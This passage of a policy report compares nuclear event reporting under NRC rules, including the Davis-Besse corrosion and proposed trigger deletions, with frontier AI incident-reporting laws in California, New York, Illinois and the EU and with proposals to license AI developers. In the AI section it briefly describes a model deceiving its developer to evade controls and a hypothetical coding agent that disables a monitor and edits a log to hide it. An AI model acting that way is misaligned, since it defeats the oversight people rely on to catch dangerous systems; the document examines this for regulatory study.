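Davis-Besse had only green grades until the discovery, and its reputation as a good performer led to less scrutiny. Under the NRC's 2026 screening criteria, inspectors who saw similar deposits would have even less reason to put them in a report.

### What the reviews blamed

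The NRC's task force concluded that the damage was preventable. It faulted the agency, the plant and the industry for not following up on experience elsewhere. It also faulted Davis-Besse for giving safety problems too little attention, and the NRC for not using available information when assessing the plant. The task force made 51 recommendations in September 2002, and senior managers endorsed all but two, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*.

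The NRC's inspector general was harsher about the delayed shutdown. In December 2002 his office concluded that the agency had agreed to the delay largely to reduce the financial impact on FirstEnergy. The commissioners unanimously rejected most of his findings. Meserve (2003) replied as the NRC's chairman in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, accepting part of one finding and calling the other four "unjustified, unfair, and misleading".

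GAO found nothing in the NRC's records that would settle the dispute. The agency had not documented the meeting where it made the decision, and it took a year to send FirstEnergy its reasons. NIRS, a group opposed to nuclear power, argued from internal emails that the agency had knowingly violated its own safety policies. GAO's criticism, which is easier to defend, was that staff had borrowed guidance meant for licence amendments, followed only part of it, and left too few records for anyone to judge whether the decision was reasonable.

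The inspector general's second inquiry, in October 2003, caused less conflict. It examined the April 2000 outage and blamed poor communication for leaving senior regional managers largely unaware of repeated reports of acid leaks. Collins (2004), in *Response to Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry Case No. 03-02S*, agreed on behalf of the NRC's staff that the agency's programmes needed improvement.

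GAO recommended that the NRC find ways to detect a decline in a licensee's approach to safety, write specific guidance for shutdown decisions, and track whether its responses to incidents worked. The NRC rejected the first two, saying that looking for early signs of decline would draw it into managing plants and that its shutdown guidance was sufficient.

The NRC also complained that GAO had overlooked how heavily a regulator must rely on licensees for complete and accurate information. GAO replied that oversight should not rely unduly on licensees' duty to provide it. GAO had the stronger case on the corrosion, because several of the warning signs were already in the NRC's inspection reports. The NRC's argument applies better to the negotiations of late 2001, when FirstEnergy's employees misled the agency.

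### What changed afterwards

The NRC ordered licensees with vulnerable vessel heads to inspect the heads using methods that can detect cracks before they leak. In December 2004 it set up a programme to collect and analyse operating experience, including a daily meeting to screen event reports. It trained inspectors on boric acid, made safety culture part of its inspections and began auditing every three years whether licensees kept their commitments. It also set the 90 percent minimum for staffing resident inspector posts.

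These changes concern inspection, training and the use of information, and none of them adds a reporting trigger. In 2010, tests required by the new inspection rules found flaws in 24 nozzles of Davis-Besse's replacement head, where cracking had begun unusually early. There was a little boric acid on the surface, but the steel underneath was sound.

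## Are the rules asking for too many reports?

The nuclear industry thinks the rules ask for too many reports. In 2018 it asked the NRC to drop every telephone report except those about declared emergencies, and in 2024 NRC staff proposed deleting six of the eleven non-emergency triggers. The case for deletion is good for some of the six, such as the start of a backup system after a scram, because the licensee must phone in the scram anyway. The case is weak for the loss of a safety function, because that can happen without a scram or any other visible disturbance. The deletions would also save the industry only about $2,600 a year per reactor. The NRC proposed another update to these rules in September 2026, but licensees must follow the existing ones until a final rule takes effect.

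### What the NRC relaxed in 2000

In October 2000 the NRC rewrote both reporting rules. It wanted fewer reports about events of little importance, and deadlines that matched the time when it might need to act. The main changes to the deadlines were:

| Event | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Operators begin a shutdown that the technical specifications require | 1 hour | 4 hours |
| Emergency core cooling water enters the reactor's cooling system, or should have done | 1 hour | 4 hours |
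| An operating plant is seriously degraded or in an unanalysed condition | 1 hour | 8 hours |
| The plant suffers a major loss of its ability to assess an emergency, respond or communicate | 1 hour | 8 hours |
| A listed safety system starts | 4 hours | 8 hours |
| A condition could have prevented a safety function | 4 hours | 8 hours |
| A contaminated person needs transport to hospital | 4 hours | 8 hours |
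| Written LER | 30 days | 60 days |

Scrams and planned news releases kept their four-hour deadline because the NRC might need to follow a scram as it developed or answer questions from a worried public. The longer deadline for LERs gave licensees more time to find the cause before writing the report.

The NRC also narrowed several triggers. Licensees used to have to call within an hour if they found an operating plant outside its design basis, even if the discrepancy did little to reduce safety. For example, a pipe support missing one of its four bolts might no longer meet its design requirements, although the pipe would still survive an earthquake. The NRC dropped the design-basis trigger and kept the one for unanalysed conditions that significantly degrade safety. To catch more serious design problems, it also began requiring a written report when a single cause could have disabled trains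 in two or more systems.

The NRC stopped treating fires, storms and radioactive releases as separate reasons to phone, though it kept them in the rule on written reports. It also introduced the three-year limit on old events and stopped requiring a call about a lost safety function that staff had already restored when they discovered the problem.

### The industry's petition

The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, wanted to go much further. On August 2, 2018, it petitioned the NRC to remove all the non-emergency triggers from 10 CFR 50.72. The NRC announced in *Elimination of Immediate Notification Requirements for Nonemergency Events* (2021) that it would consider the issues in a rulemaking.

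The industry mainly argues that the calls duplicate other sources. Resident inspectors hear about most events at the plant, and an LER later gives a fuller account than a caller could. The industry also argues that the calls distract the people running the plant.

Reporting an event while it is still developing can distract staff from handling it. The NRC accepted a similar argument in 1983, when it decided against a 15-minute limit for reporting emergencies. But a licensee now has four or eight hours to make most of these calls, and the NRC estimates that completing the worksheet takes half an hour. It is often harder to decide before the deadline whether an ambiguous problem is reportable.

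A longer deadline would help with that and still give the NRC a report. NRC staff considered this option but expected only marginal savings, because licensees would still have to write the notifications and the NRC would still have to review them. Licensees would, however, make fewer calls that they later retract.

In July 2021, the commissioners allowed the rulemaking to proceed but barred the staff from pursuing changes that would shift the work of gathering, verifying and communicating information from licensees to resident inspectors. The staff also had to stop if the costs outweighed the benefits, or if the change would unacceptably reduce the NRC's awareness of what was happening at plants.

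### What the staff proposed in 2024

The staff sent their proposal to the commissioners on June 10, 2024, in a paper numbered SECY-24-0049, the NRC's *Proposed Rule* (2024). The table shows what it would do to each non-emergency trigger, and whether the licensee would still have to submit an LER:

| Trigger | Proposal | LER still required? |
|---|---|---|
| Departure from the technical specifications in an emergency | Keep | Yes |
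| Shutdown required by the technical specifications | Keep | Only if completed |
| Scram while the reactor is critical | Keep | Yes |
| Seriously degraded plant | Keep, with clearer guidance | Yes |
| Unanalysed condition that significantly degrades safety | Keep, with clearer guidance | Yes |
| Emergency core cooling | Delete | Yes |
| Start of a listed safety system | Delete | Yes |
| Possible loss of a safety function | Delete | Yes |
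| News release or notice to another agency | Delete | No |
| Contaminated person taken to hospital | Delete | No |
| Major loss of emergency or communications capability | Delete | No |

The staff had recommended the same deletions in November 2022. They received 12 sets of comments and changed none of their recommendations.

Licensees could also report some events through an online portal instead of by telephone. The portal would send each report to the duty officer at headquarters and to the specialists who track operating experience. It would save time, but the duty officer would have to call back with any questions.

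Starts of emergency core cooling and other safety systems are probably the safest reporting triggers to delete. When these systems respond to a real problem at full power, the reactor usually scrams too, so the NRC would still get a call about the scram. The NRC would lose more information when the reactor was already shut down, or when a diesel generator started because one part of the plant lost power while the reactor kept running.

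There is a stronger case for keeping the safety-function trigger, because when engineers find a defect that would stop both trains of a system, there may be no scram to report. But the trigger also produces some less urgent calls. At many boiling-water reactors, operators must report a failure of the single high-pressure injection pump even if other systems could cool the core.

A licensee might still have to phone in a lost safety function as a seriously degraded or unanalysed condition, but it would have to decide whether the problem was serious or significant enough. The staff were already trying to clarify this, and they issued draft guidance on both triggers in April 2024. Most of the triggers they would delete describe things that are easier to observe, such as water entering the reactor or an injured worker leaving in an ambulance. The shorter list would therefore depend more on the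 licensee's judgement.

### What the deletions would save

The NRC's *Regulatory Analysis for the Proposed Rule* estimates the effect over the remaining life of today's reactors, in 2023 dollars. Savings in later years count for less in the middle column, which uses a discount rate of 7 percent:

| Who gains or pays | 7 percent discount rate | Undiscounted |
|---|---|---|
| NRC | $2.20 million | $4.78 million |
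| Industry | $1.72 million | $3.69 million |
| State and local governments | −$0.25 million | −$0.33 million |
| Total | $3.66 million | $8.13 million |

At the 7 percent rate, the staff were 90 percent confident that the total would be between $1.58 million and $6.06 million. The result depends most on how many notifications licensees would otherwise make each year. The estimate includes the costs and savings of the online portal, so it does not measure the deletions alone. It leaves out small modular and advanced reactors.

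The companies that asked for the change would save less than the NRC would. The industry's undiscounted saving is $3.69 million over 1,431 reactor-years, or about $2,600 per reactor per year. A 1,000-megawatt plant that sells $960,000 of electricity a day takes in that much in about four minutes.

State and local governments would face costs because some may write their own rules to keep getting the reports. Commenters told the NRC that Connecticut and Vermont might require the reports. Vermont has no operating reactor. The staff assumed that Connecticut's Millstone plant would continue to make every report and save nothing.

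A more important limitation is that the analysis lists "improvement in knowledge", public health and the general public among the matters that the proposal would not affect. It therefore compares only administrative costs and gives no value to the information that the NRC and the public would lose.

A rough calculation shows how useful the six reports would have to be. The total undiscounted saving is about $5,700 per reactor per year, and the long shutdown at Davis-Besse cost its owner about $640 million. The reports would pay for themselves if they prevented one loss of that size every

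$640 million ÷ $5,700 = about 112,000 reactor-years,

or roughly once in 1,200 years across 95 reactors. This is a low bar, but the reports would have to clear it by preventing losses that a scram report, a resident inspector or a later LER would not have prevented.

The best-known useful calls do not support keeping these six. FirstEnergy phoned in the leak at Davis-Besse as serious degradation, and the 2012 electrical fault at Byron tripped the reactor. Both events would still be reportable under the staff's proposal.

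### Would inspectors and LERs fill the gap?

States and public-interest groups object that without the calls, the public would learn less, the NRC could not respond as quickly, and analysts would have less data on trends. Some NRC employees shared these concerns. One formally refused to agree to the proposal, and another suggested alternatives to some of the deletions.

The NRC normally posts an event notification on its website by the next business day. An LER can take up to 60 days, and the licensee need not write one for a news release, a contaminated patient or a loss of emergency capability. The staff acknowledged that headquarters and the public would learn of some events later. Events under the deleted triggers would no longer appear in the operations centre's database, the NRC's internal tracking system or its public website. Managers and specialists at headquarters would hear of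 them only if staff identified them through other routine channels.

The employee who refused to agree argued that this went against the NRC's principle of openness. The staff replied that the agency would stay aware enough of these events through routine inspection and LERs. That reply answers the objection about trends for the three deleted triggers that still require an LER, because the written reports contain more detail than the calls. It is much less convincing for the other three.

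The dissenting employee and the staff also disagreed about resident inspectors. The employee said the proposal would shift the reporting burden to them, which the commissioners had forbidden. The staff said residents would not have to gather, verify or communicate anything beyond what existing processes require. They could both be right, because residents might have no new formal duty, but headquarters would often depend on them to pass on news that licensees now deliver themselves. The staff made this argument before the NRC cut its routine inspections in 2026.

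A delay in reporting could affect whether the NRC carries out a special inspection. NRC staff should generally record their evaluation within seven days of an event, but the licensee has 60 days to submit an LER. If a resident inspector did not recognise the importance of a lost safety function, the regional office might not evaluate the event until the LER arrived. Deleting the news-release trigger would also remove the phone call that can prompt a special inspection into an event that has alarmed the public.

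The employee who suggested alternatives wanted the NRC to keep the triggers for emergency core cooling, other safety-system starts and lost safety functions, but to consider giving plants more than eight hours to report. Operators would be under less pressure, and headquarters would still find out within days. The employee also wanted the NRC either to keep the trigger for communications failures or to ask states how deleting it might affect their ability to protect the public in an emergency.

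Extending the deadline for the safety-function trigger seems better than deleting the trigger. If licensees had 72 hours to report, their engineers could usually establish whether both trains were affected, and the NRC would still know in time to complete its seven-day evaluation. The news-release and medical triggers are easier to give up, because the events they cover often pose little danger to the reactor and another organisation usually knows about them already. The staff considered replacing the medical call with a new LER requirement, which would have kept a public record, but proposed deleting the trigger without a replacement.

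### The shorter list for Part 53 plants

In March 2026 the NRC adopted a shorter list of reporting triggers for plants licensed under Part 53. The list, in Section 53.1630, omits five of the six triggers that the 2024 proposal would delete. It keeps the trigger for losing emergency and communications capability, which might be the one that matters most to state officials planning an evacuation.

Differences in reactor design explain some of the omissions, but not why the safety-function trigger was left out. Its omission suggests that the NRC has become less interested in prompt calls about safeguards that could have failed.

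Existing plants cannot use the shorter list, because 10 CFR 50.72 still applies to them. It also applies to a new design if the company chooses an older licensing route over Part 53, so two reactors of the same type could now have different reporting duties. The dissenting employee complained in 2024 that the staff had not fully considered new designs.

### The September 2026 proposal

The staff had expected their rule to take effect in 2026, but 50.72 still contained all six triggers in July of that year. By then the NRC was working on a much broader rule, "Regulatory Enhancements for Reactor Licensing, Decommissioning, and Operational Oversight". *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026), which lists the NRC's rulemaking plans as of February 2, gives it high priority.

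On July 17, the broader proposal reached the White House office that reviews federal regulations, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), a group that supports advanced reactors. The NRC unveiled it on September 11. *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* (Goldberg, 2026) says the executive order behind the proposal directed the agency to refocus on encouraging new nuclear power.

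Hale's summary lists an update to non-emergency reporting but does not name a trigger or deadline, or say whether the NRC has adopted the staff's 2024 list. The update could cover the six deletions on that list, the industry's request to remove every non-emergency call, or a milder change such as longer deadlines. Hale mentions alignment with Part 53 only for financial qualifications, so the new framework's shorter list may reflect the NRC's thinking but does not prove what it will do at existing plants.

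The summary is no more specific about LERs, so it is unclear whether the planned cut in routine reporting includes changes to 10 CFR 50.73. It also lists clearer requirements for reporting defects and noncompliance. Those may cover the duty to report defective parts, which comes from a different set of rules.

People have 30 days from publication to comment on the whole package. The staff had planned to allow 60 days for the telephone triggers alone. The NRC must then address the comments before the White House reviews the rule again. Reporting is one of ten subjects in Hale's summary, alongside earthquake design and decommissioning, so it may get less attention than it would have in a separate rule.

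If the NRC deletes a trigger and later regrets it, the backfitting rule would probably not prevent the agency from restoring it. The staff reasoned in 2024 that deleting the triggers was not a backfit, partly because a plant does not need these reports to operate, and the same reasoning probably applies to restoring one. The practical obstacle is how long restoring it could take, since the industry's petition was already more than eight years old when the NRC announced the September proposal.

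### Missed and late reports

Unnecessary reports are easier to count than missing ones because retracted calls stay in the NRC's database. Evidence about missing reports comes mostly from inspections and from events that attracted attention for another reason.

Under-reporting does happen. Examples include the late calls before 1980, the two corroded vessel heads missing from the LERs, and the plant staff who thought that telling a resident inspector was enough. These cases don't show how often it happens, and they have different remedies. If staff misunderstand the rule, a shorter list or clearer guidance could help. If nobody has recognised the fault, as with the corrosion at Davis-Besse, better inspection would help more than changing the reporting triggers, which would do little.

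The NRC could estimate how often licensees miss or delay the calls. Eight of the eleven non-emergency triggers also require an LER in at least some cases, so analysts could take a sample of LERs, identify those that should have had a matching call, and check whether the licensee made it on time. This check would take little work, but it would miss any event for which the licensee neither called nor filed an LER. To find those events, inspectors could compare control-room logs, maintenance records and ambulance records with the NRC's database.

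### How to tell whether a trigger is worth its cost

The number of reports is a poor measure of their value. A trigger that produces only one call a year may be worth keeping if that call lets the NRC warn other plants about a dangerous defect, while a hundred calls may be worthless if resident inspectors already know about every event.

For each trigger, the NRC would need to record:

- how many calls it received, and how many licensees later retracted;
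- how much time licensees and NRC staff spent on them;
- whether the call told the agency something that it did not already know;
- what anyone did as a result before the LER arrived, such as sending inspectors or warning another plant.

In an invented example, a trigger brings 60 calls a year, and each costs the licensee and the NRC a combined $2,000, for a total of $120,000. If two of those calls lead the NRC to act earlier, each useful call costs $60,000. The agency could then ask whether acting earlier was worth that much, and whether a 72-hour deadline would have worked as well.

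A lack of useful calls is harder to interpret when the trigger is meant for rare events. Suppose a call would prove valuable once in 20 years on average, across all plants. The chance of seeing no such call in ten years is about 61 percent, so a decade without one would be weak evidence for deleting the trigger. Analysts could also study past accidents and near misses to see which trigger would have given the earliest warning.

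The NRC could also test a change before making it permanent. For two years, it could let some licensees report lost safety functions online within 72 hours while others kept the eight-hour deadline. If the agency found no case where the delay had mattered, that would be a better argument for relaxing the rule than an estimate of the administrative costs.

### Example: the 02:00 trip under the 2024 proposal

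In the hypothetical event, a pressurised-water reactor tripped at 02:00 on Monday, and auxiliary feedwater pump A failed shortly after starting. The staff's proposal would change the licensee's telephone duties as follows:

| What happened | Call under the current rule | Call under the 2024 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| The reactor trips | By 06:00 on Monday | By 06:00 on Monday |
| Auxiliary feedwater starts | By about 10:00 on Monday | None |
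| Pump A fails while pump B is available | None | None |

The licensee would save almost nothing, because it would still have to phone in the scram and would very likely mention the auxiliary feedwater system on the same call.

The proposal would matter more if the reactor had not tripped. Suppose that at 14:00, while the reactor is at full power, engineers find the same wrong part in both auxiliary feedwater pumps. Under the current rule, the licensee has to call by 22:00 because the plant could have lost a safety function. Under the proposal, the licensee would have to call only if it judged the plant seriously degraded or in an unanalysed condition that significantly degraded safety.

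Many licensees would probably decide that two broken pumps met that test. But a licensee that quickly replaced both parts might conclude the problem was over and wait up to 60 days to file its LER. Another plant with the same part in both its pumps could keep running during those weeks without knowing that it had no working auxiliary feedwater.

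## What must AI developers report today, and what follows?

California and the European Union already require frontier AI developers to report certain safety incidents, and New York and Illinois will do so from January 1, 2027. None of these regimes requires an operating licence that a regulator could suspend. The state agencies can review a report and pass it on, and the state attorney general can sue a large developer that broke the rules. The European Commission has more power, because it can ask a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market. US senators have proposed licensing since 2023, but Congress has not enacted it.

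### The four regimes

The three state laws share a template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California set it with *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025). SB 53 applies to anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million counts as "large" and has extra duties.

New York's governor signed the final version of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* on March 27, 2026. Illinois followed on July 6 with its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

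The EU's reporting duty comes from its AI Act and covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk above 10²⁵ training operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) spells out the duty for developers that choose to sign it.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
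| Who must report | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | Same | Same | Providers of models with systemic risk |
| What counts | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | Same | Same | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law |
| Must harm have occurred? | For three of the four kinds | Same | Same | Yes, but the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
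| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay". The Code sets 2 to 15 days |
| What starts the clock | Discovering the incident | Determining that it occurred, or learning enough for a reasonable belief | Learning enough for a reasonable belief | Under the Code, becoming aware of the model's involvement |
| Who receives it | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
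| Is it published? | No. Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | No. Yearly summary from 2028 | No. Yearly summary from 2029 | No duty to publish |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

All three states also require developers to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Even this deadline is three times as long as the NRC's longest deadline for telephone reports.

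The state laws may not last in their present form. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* describes a White House executive order that seeks to limit such laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts in broadband funding. Each state also lets its agency accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule in place of the state's rule.

### Most triggers wait for harm

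The states define a critical safety incident as any of the following:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

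A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

If thieves copied a frontier model's weights but nobody had yet been hurt, the first trigger would not require the developer to report the theft in any of the three states, although the thieves could misuse the model for years. In a comparable case, a reactor licensee that had lost a safeguard but suffered no damage would usually have to call the NRC within hours.

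California's legislators chose to limit some kinds of incident under SB 53 to those that actually result in harm. An analysis by the California Legislature lists this change among the bill's amendments.

Only the fourth kind works like a nuclear precursor, and its conditions are narrow. If a coding agent edits a log to hide that it has switched off a monitor, the developer must report it only if the deception materially increased catastrophic risk, and the developer is the first to judge whether it did. An agent that openly ignored the monitor would not meet the trigger, because it deceived nobody. The trigger also excludes behaviour during tests designed to provoke deception, which is sensible because developers would otherwise have a reason to test less.

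Large developers must also send the state agencies summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. They must do so even if no incident has occurred, but they decide what to assess and how.

The EU definition also requires harm, though much less of it. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) describes a serious incident as a malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of the listed results, which include a single death. If a fault in the underlying model caused a hospital's software to misread a scan and one patient died, the model's provider would have to report it in the EU. The three states would probably not require a report, because nobody had lost control of the model.

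The Code goes further than the Act on cybersecurity breaches. According to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories must report a serious breach within five days. The Code counts the theft of model weights as such a breach, so this theft, which the American laws omit, is reportable in Europe, at least for developers that have signed.

### When the clock starts

Small differences in wording can change a state deadline by days. Suppose engineers find logs on Monday that give them good reason to believe an incident occurred, and an internal committee confirms it on Friday. In Illinois, the 72-hour reporting period starts on Monday, so the report is due on Thursday.

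Under New York's law, the 72 hours start at the determination or the reasonable belief. The natural reading is that they start at whichever comes first, which is again Thursday, but a developer could argue that they start at Friday's determination. Illinois avoided this ambiguity by leaving out the determination. California's 15 days start at "discovering" the incident, but the law does not define the word, so they could start on either day.

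*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls the 72-hour deadline a marked departure from California's 15 days. In practice, a developer that operates in all three states will have to meet the shortest deadline.

In the EU, the Code sorts incidents by severity:

- 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach;
- 10 days for a death;
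- 15 days for other serious harm to health, breaches of fundamental rights, or serious damage to property or the environment.

ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that a reasonable suspicion that the model caused a disruption is enough to require a report. The two-day deadline runs from when the developer learns of the model's involvement, which can be long after the event. If a power company's control software failed in March and the developer learned only in June that its model was part of that software, the two days would start in June.

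### What the report must contain

A state report can be very short. The developer gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. The reporting forms in all three states must also include a question about whether the incident involved internal use of a model. No state requires the developer to explain the cause or say what it will change, both of which the NRC requires in an LER. A developer that learns more later "may" amend its report but does not have to.

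New York could close this gap without a new law, because its office can make rules and may consider requiring further information after a critical safety incident.

The Code calls for much more, including an analysis of the root cause, the developer's response and any patterns, such as near misses, that may be connected to the incident. Signatories must update the report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then submit a final report within 60 days. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that signatories must keep the records for years. The Commission published a reporting template on November 4, 2025, whose fields match the Code's requirements, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

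Signatories must also gather information before anything goes wrong. This is because signs of an approaching incident are often scattered and easily lost by the time the provider knows about it, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. For example, a provider that deletes its logs every week could not reconstruct an attack that began a month earlier.

The public will see little of these reports, because all three states exempt them from public-records laws and the yearly summaries will be anonymous and aggregated. Other developers will therefore be unable to look up an incident and check their own models for the same weakness, as a plant owner can with an LER. The California Legislature reasoned that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response. That is a good reason to withhold details of a weakness that attackers could still use, but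 a weaker reason to keep a report secret after every developer has fixed the problem.

### What state authorities can do after a report

The California Office of Emergency Services must review each developer's report and may then send it to the governor, the Legislature, the federal government or another state agency. SB 53 gives the office no power to inspect the developer, demand its records or order changes. New York and Illinois give their agencies similar roles.

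Only the attorney general can sue for the main fines. A large developer can owe one if it:

- fails to report an incident;
- fails to publish or send a required document;
- makes a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its safety framework, unless it did so reasonably and in good faith;
- breaks its own safety framework.

The incident itself is not a violation of these laws. A developer that lost control of a model would face no penalty under them if it had followed its framework and reported the incident on time, though it might still be liable to victims under other laws.

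An incident report can still reveal that a developer violated its own framework. Suppose the framework states that two people must approve any access to model weights, and the report shows that only one person approved the access that led to a theft. The attorney general could then sue the developer for violating its framework. An LER can similarly reveal that a plant violated its technical specifications, but the NRC approves those specifications, while an AI developer writes its own framework and so has a reason to keep its commitments vague.

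The fines are also small for companies of this size. The maximum for a first violation is 0.2 percent of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as large. California's bill originally allowed fines of up to $10 million, and New York's original act allowed up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The NRC's maximum of $372,240 per violation is lower, but it can apply to each day a violation continues, so a three-day reactor violation could cost more than a first AI violation.

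All three states require smaller developers to report incidents, but the main fines apply only to large developers. A company with $400 million in revenue that trained a frontier model and hid an incident would break the law but would not owe a fine for failing to report it.

From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, the first such requirement in any state, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The auditor checks compliance with the part of the law on frameworks and transparency. Incident reporting is in a different part, so the auditor does not have to look for unreported incidents. The auditor may still find some, because the framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to incidents.

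### What the European Commission can do

The AI Act gives the Commission a sequence of powers that looks more like the NRC's:

1. **Ask for information.** The Commission can require documents and answers from the provider.
2. **Evaluate the model.** It can demand access to the model and appoint independent experts to test it.
3. **Talk to the provider.** The AI Office may start a "structured dialogue" before it requests any measure. If the provider offers adequate commitments on a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding, much as the NRC does with a confirmatory order.
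4. **Request measures.** The Commission can ask the provider to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
5. **Fine the provider.** Refusing a request for information, access or measures can bring the same maximum fine as breaking the Act.

The Commission could begin using these enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. An incident report does not automatically trigger any of the steps, and the Commission can begin without one.

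For a company with a worldwide turnover of $20 billion, a fine of 3 percent of turnover would be $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

The European Commission's power to restrict a model under *Article 93* is the nearest equivalent to suspending a licence. The Commission can request measures that reduce a risk only after evaluating the model and finding "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. The clause on restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model does not repeat that condition. It requires only that the request be "necessary and appropriate", the general test for all such measures. A court might still expect strong evidence for the most severe measure.

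Providers also have procedural rights. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* reproduces a recital, an explanatory passage of the Act, that gives them the rights in the EU's general rules on product supervision. The authority must state its reasons and normally give the company at least ten working days to respond before it acts, although it can move faster in an emergency. The NRC similarly has an ordinary route and an immediate one for issuing orders.

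But restricting a model's market access is narrower than stopping a reactor. The restriction covers only the EU market, so the developer could keep selling the model elsewhere and might keep training its successor. If the danger came from the developer's internal use of the model in California, removing it from sale in Europe would do little. The effect also depends on how the developer distributes the model. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can cut off European customers within minutes, but no developer can recall published weights that people have already downloaded.

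### Registration is not a licence

New York and Illinois each have a rule that resembles licensing. From January 1, 2027, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the cost of administering that state's law. The developer must renew the statement every two years in New York and every year in Illinois.

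The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, but contains nothing about safety. Neither law lets the agency reject a company because its models are dangerous or cancel the filing after an incident. A developer that does not file can be fined $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1 percent of the revenue of any company the rule covers.

The EU requires more before release. Signatories to the Code must send the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report before they place a model on the market. But they do not have to wait for approval, so the Commission grants no permission that it could later suspend.

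### Proposals for a real licence

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable AI systems and be able to revoke those licences. That September two of the subcommittee's senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, published a framework for such a law. Under it, an independent body would license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models and could audit companies that applied for a licence.

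The framework made incident reporting a condition of the licence, alongside risk management, testing before release and controls on data. A developer without a reporting programme could therefore lose its licence or fail to get one. The framework did not cover what the regulator should do after receiving a report, such as when to send inspectors or review the licence, although these steps take up most of the NRC's procedures.

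The senators took a different approach in September 2025 with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers to put advanced systems through a testing programme at the Department of Energy. Developers that did not comply would be barred from deploying their systems and fined at least $1 million a day. The department would also recommend to Congress a permanent system of oversight, which could include licensing. The programme would study the likelihood of incidents such as a loss of control, but under the bill an actual incident would not trigger a review of permission to deploy.

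The choice of the Department of Energy is odd, because Congress created the NRC to separate nuclear regulation from promotion. The department inherited the promotional role, and it also develops and uses AI in its own laboratories.

California has considered a voluntary alternative. A Senate Judiciary Committee analysis describes a bill under which the attorney general would designate private organisations to certify AI models. The attorney general would judge each organisation on its staff's qualifications and its plan for making developers exercise "heightened care". Certification would give a developer some protection in lawsuits. A developer that lost its certification after an incident would lose that protection but could keep operating.

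These proposals borrow the general idea of a licence from older industries, but none copies the NRC's system of event triggers, graded inspections and orders. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung and colleagues made a similarly broad comparison, listing power generation, aviation, drug manufacturing and banking as industries that need licences.

### Objections to licensing AI

Critics' most common objection is that licences protect established companies. A large developer can pay for lawyers, tests and audits more easily than a new competitor, and the developers that asked for licensing in 2023 were large ones. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who supports open models, argued that year that strict controls would concentrate the technology's power in a few companies and governments. A revenue threshold such as the states' $500 million would spare most start-ups, but it would not help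 developers who publish their models' weights, because they cannot promise to control how others use them.

Another objection is that a model's size is a poor guide to its danger. Governor Gavin Newsom gave this reason in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier California bill on frontier models. He warned that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could create a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. The bill did not create a licence, but the objection applies to any licence with a computing threshold. Newsom then convened a working group on frontier models, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), and SB 53 followed in 2025 with reporting duties and the same kind of threshold. His objection supports revising the threshold regularly more than it supports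 having none, since unfamiliar dangers are likely to appear first in the most capable models.

Neel Guha and colleagues, in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2023), questioned whether licensing AI was feasible when technical standards and government expertise were both immature. This is probably the hardest objection to answer. The NRC can license a reactor because engineers can calculate what happens when a pipe breaks and turn the result into operating limits. Nobody has an equally accepted way to calculate whether a model will deceive its developer or help someone build a weapon. A regulator could start with requirements it can check, such as secure storage of model weights and honest incident reports, but a licence based on those would certify the company's conduct more than the safety of its models.

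## Which features would work in a frontier AI licence?

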